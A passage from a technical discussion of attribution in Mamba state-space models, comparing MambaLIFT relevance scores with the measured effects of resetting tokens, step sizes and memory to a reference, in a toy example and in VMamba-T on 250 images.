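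In a recurrence, the joint effects can even reverse the sign. The three-token example shows this with blank tokens as the reference, each with a value of 0 and a step size of 0.1:

| What is reset to the blank's values | Relevance (MambaLIFT) | Fall in y₃ after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| All three token values | 0.368 | 0.241 |
| All three step sizes | −0.128 | 0.058 |
| Token 1's step size only | 0.212 | 0.110 |
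| Token 2's step size only | −0.340 | −0.679 |

Resetting all the step sizes lowers the output, although their relevance of −0.128 suggests that resetting them should raise it. Token 2's large step size lowered the output only because token 1's large step size had written a lot to the state, which token 2 then erased. With both reset to 0.1, the state holds little to erase or read. Resetting the step sizes one at a time gives changes that add up to −0.569, far from the 0.058 obtained by resetting them together.

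Both columns are correct. The relevance divides the total difference of 0.241 into shares that sum to it, and each reset gives the output of a computation that one can run. But a user who reads "selection contributed −0.128" as a prediction about changing selection will get the direction of the effect wrong.

Trained models have these interactions at every level. In VMamba-T, the effect of resetting a block's whole state-space branch differed by 0.54 to 0.93 logits from the summed effects of resetting content, skip and selection separately. The average class-score difference to explain was 8.94. Later blocks add more interactions because they respond nonlinearly to whatever the reset changes. The convolution rule used in the main experiments may also have contributed to the weak correlations, since it doesn't match the gradient even for tiny changes. Kakati and Puhan don't separate these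 causes.

After a reset, a block combines content from a photograph with selection parameters computed from noise. No real image would produce this combination, so the fall in score may partly reflect the mismatch. Knockouts have the same problem, although setting an entry to zero doesn't require choosing a reference.

The results for memory as a whole show how much depends on that choice. On 250 images, Kakati and Puhan compared memory's share of the class-score difference with the effect of resetting memory in every block at once:

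| | Noise references | Average colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory's share of the relevance | 30% | 10% | 56% |
| Fall in class score after resetting memory | −29% | −25% | 15% |

With noise references, memory received 30% of the credit for the score, but resetting it *raised* the score by 29% of the difference. The signs also disagreed with the average colour as the reference. They agreed with the blurred image, but memory's share of the credit was almost four times the effect of the reset. Across images, the share and the effect had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.45, so images with a larger memory share tended to lose more, or gain less, from the reset. Relevance therefore gives some information about which predictions depend more on memory, but its size and sign don't measure the effect of removing memory.
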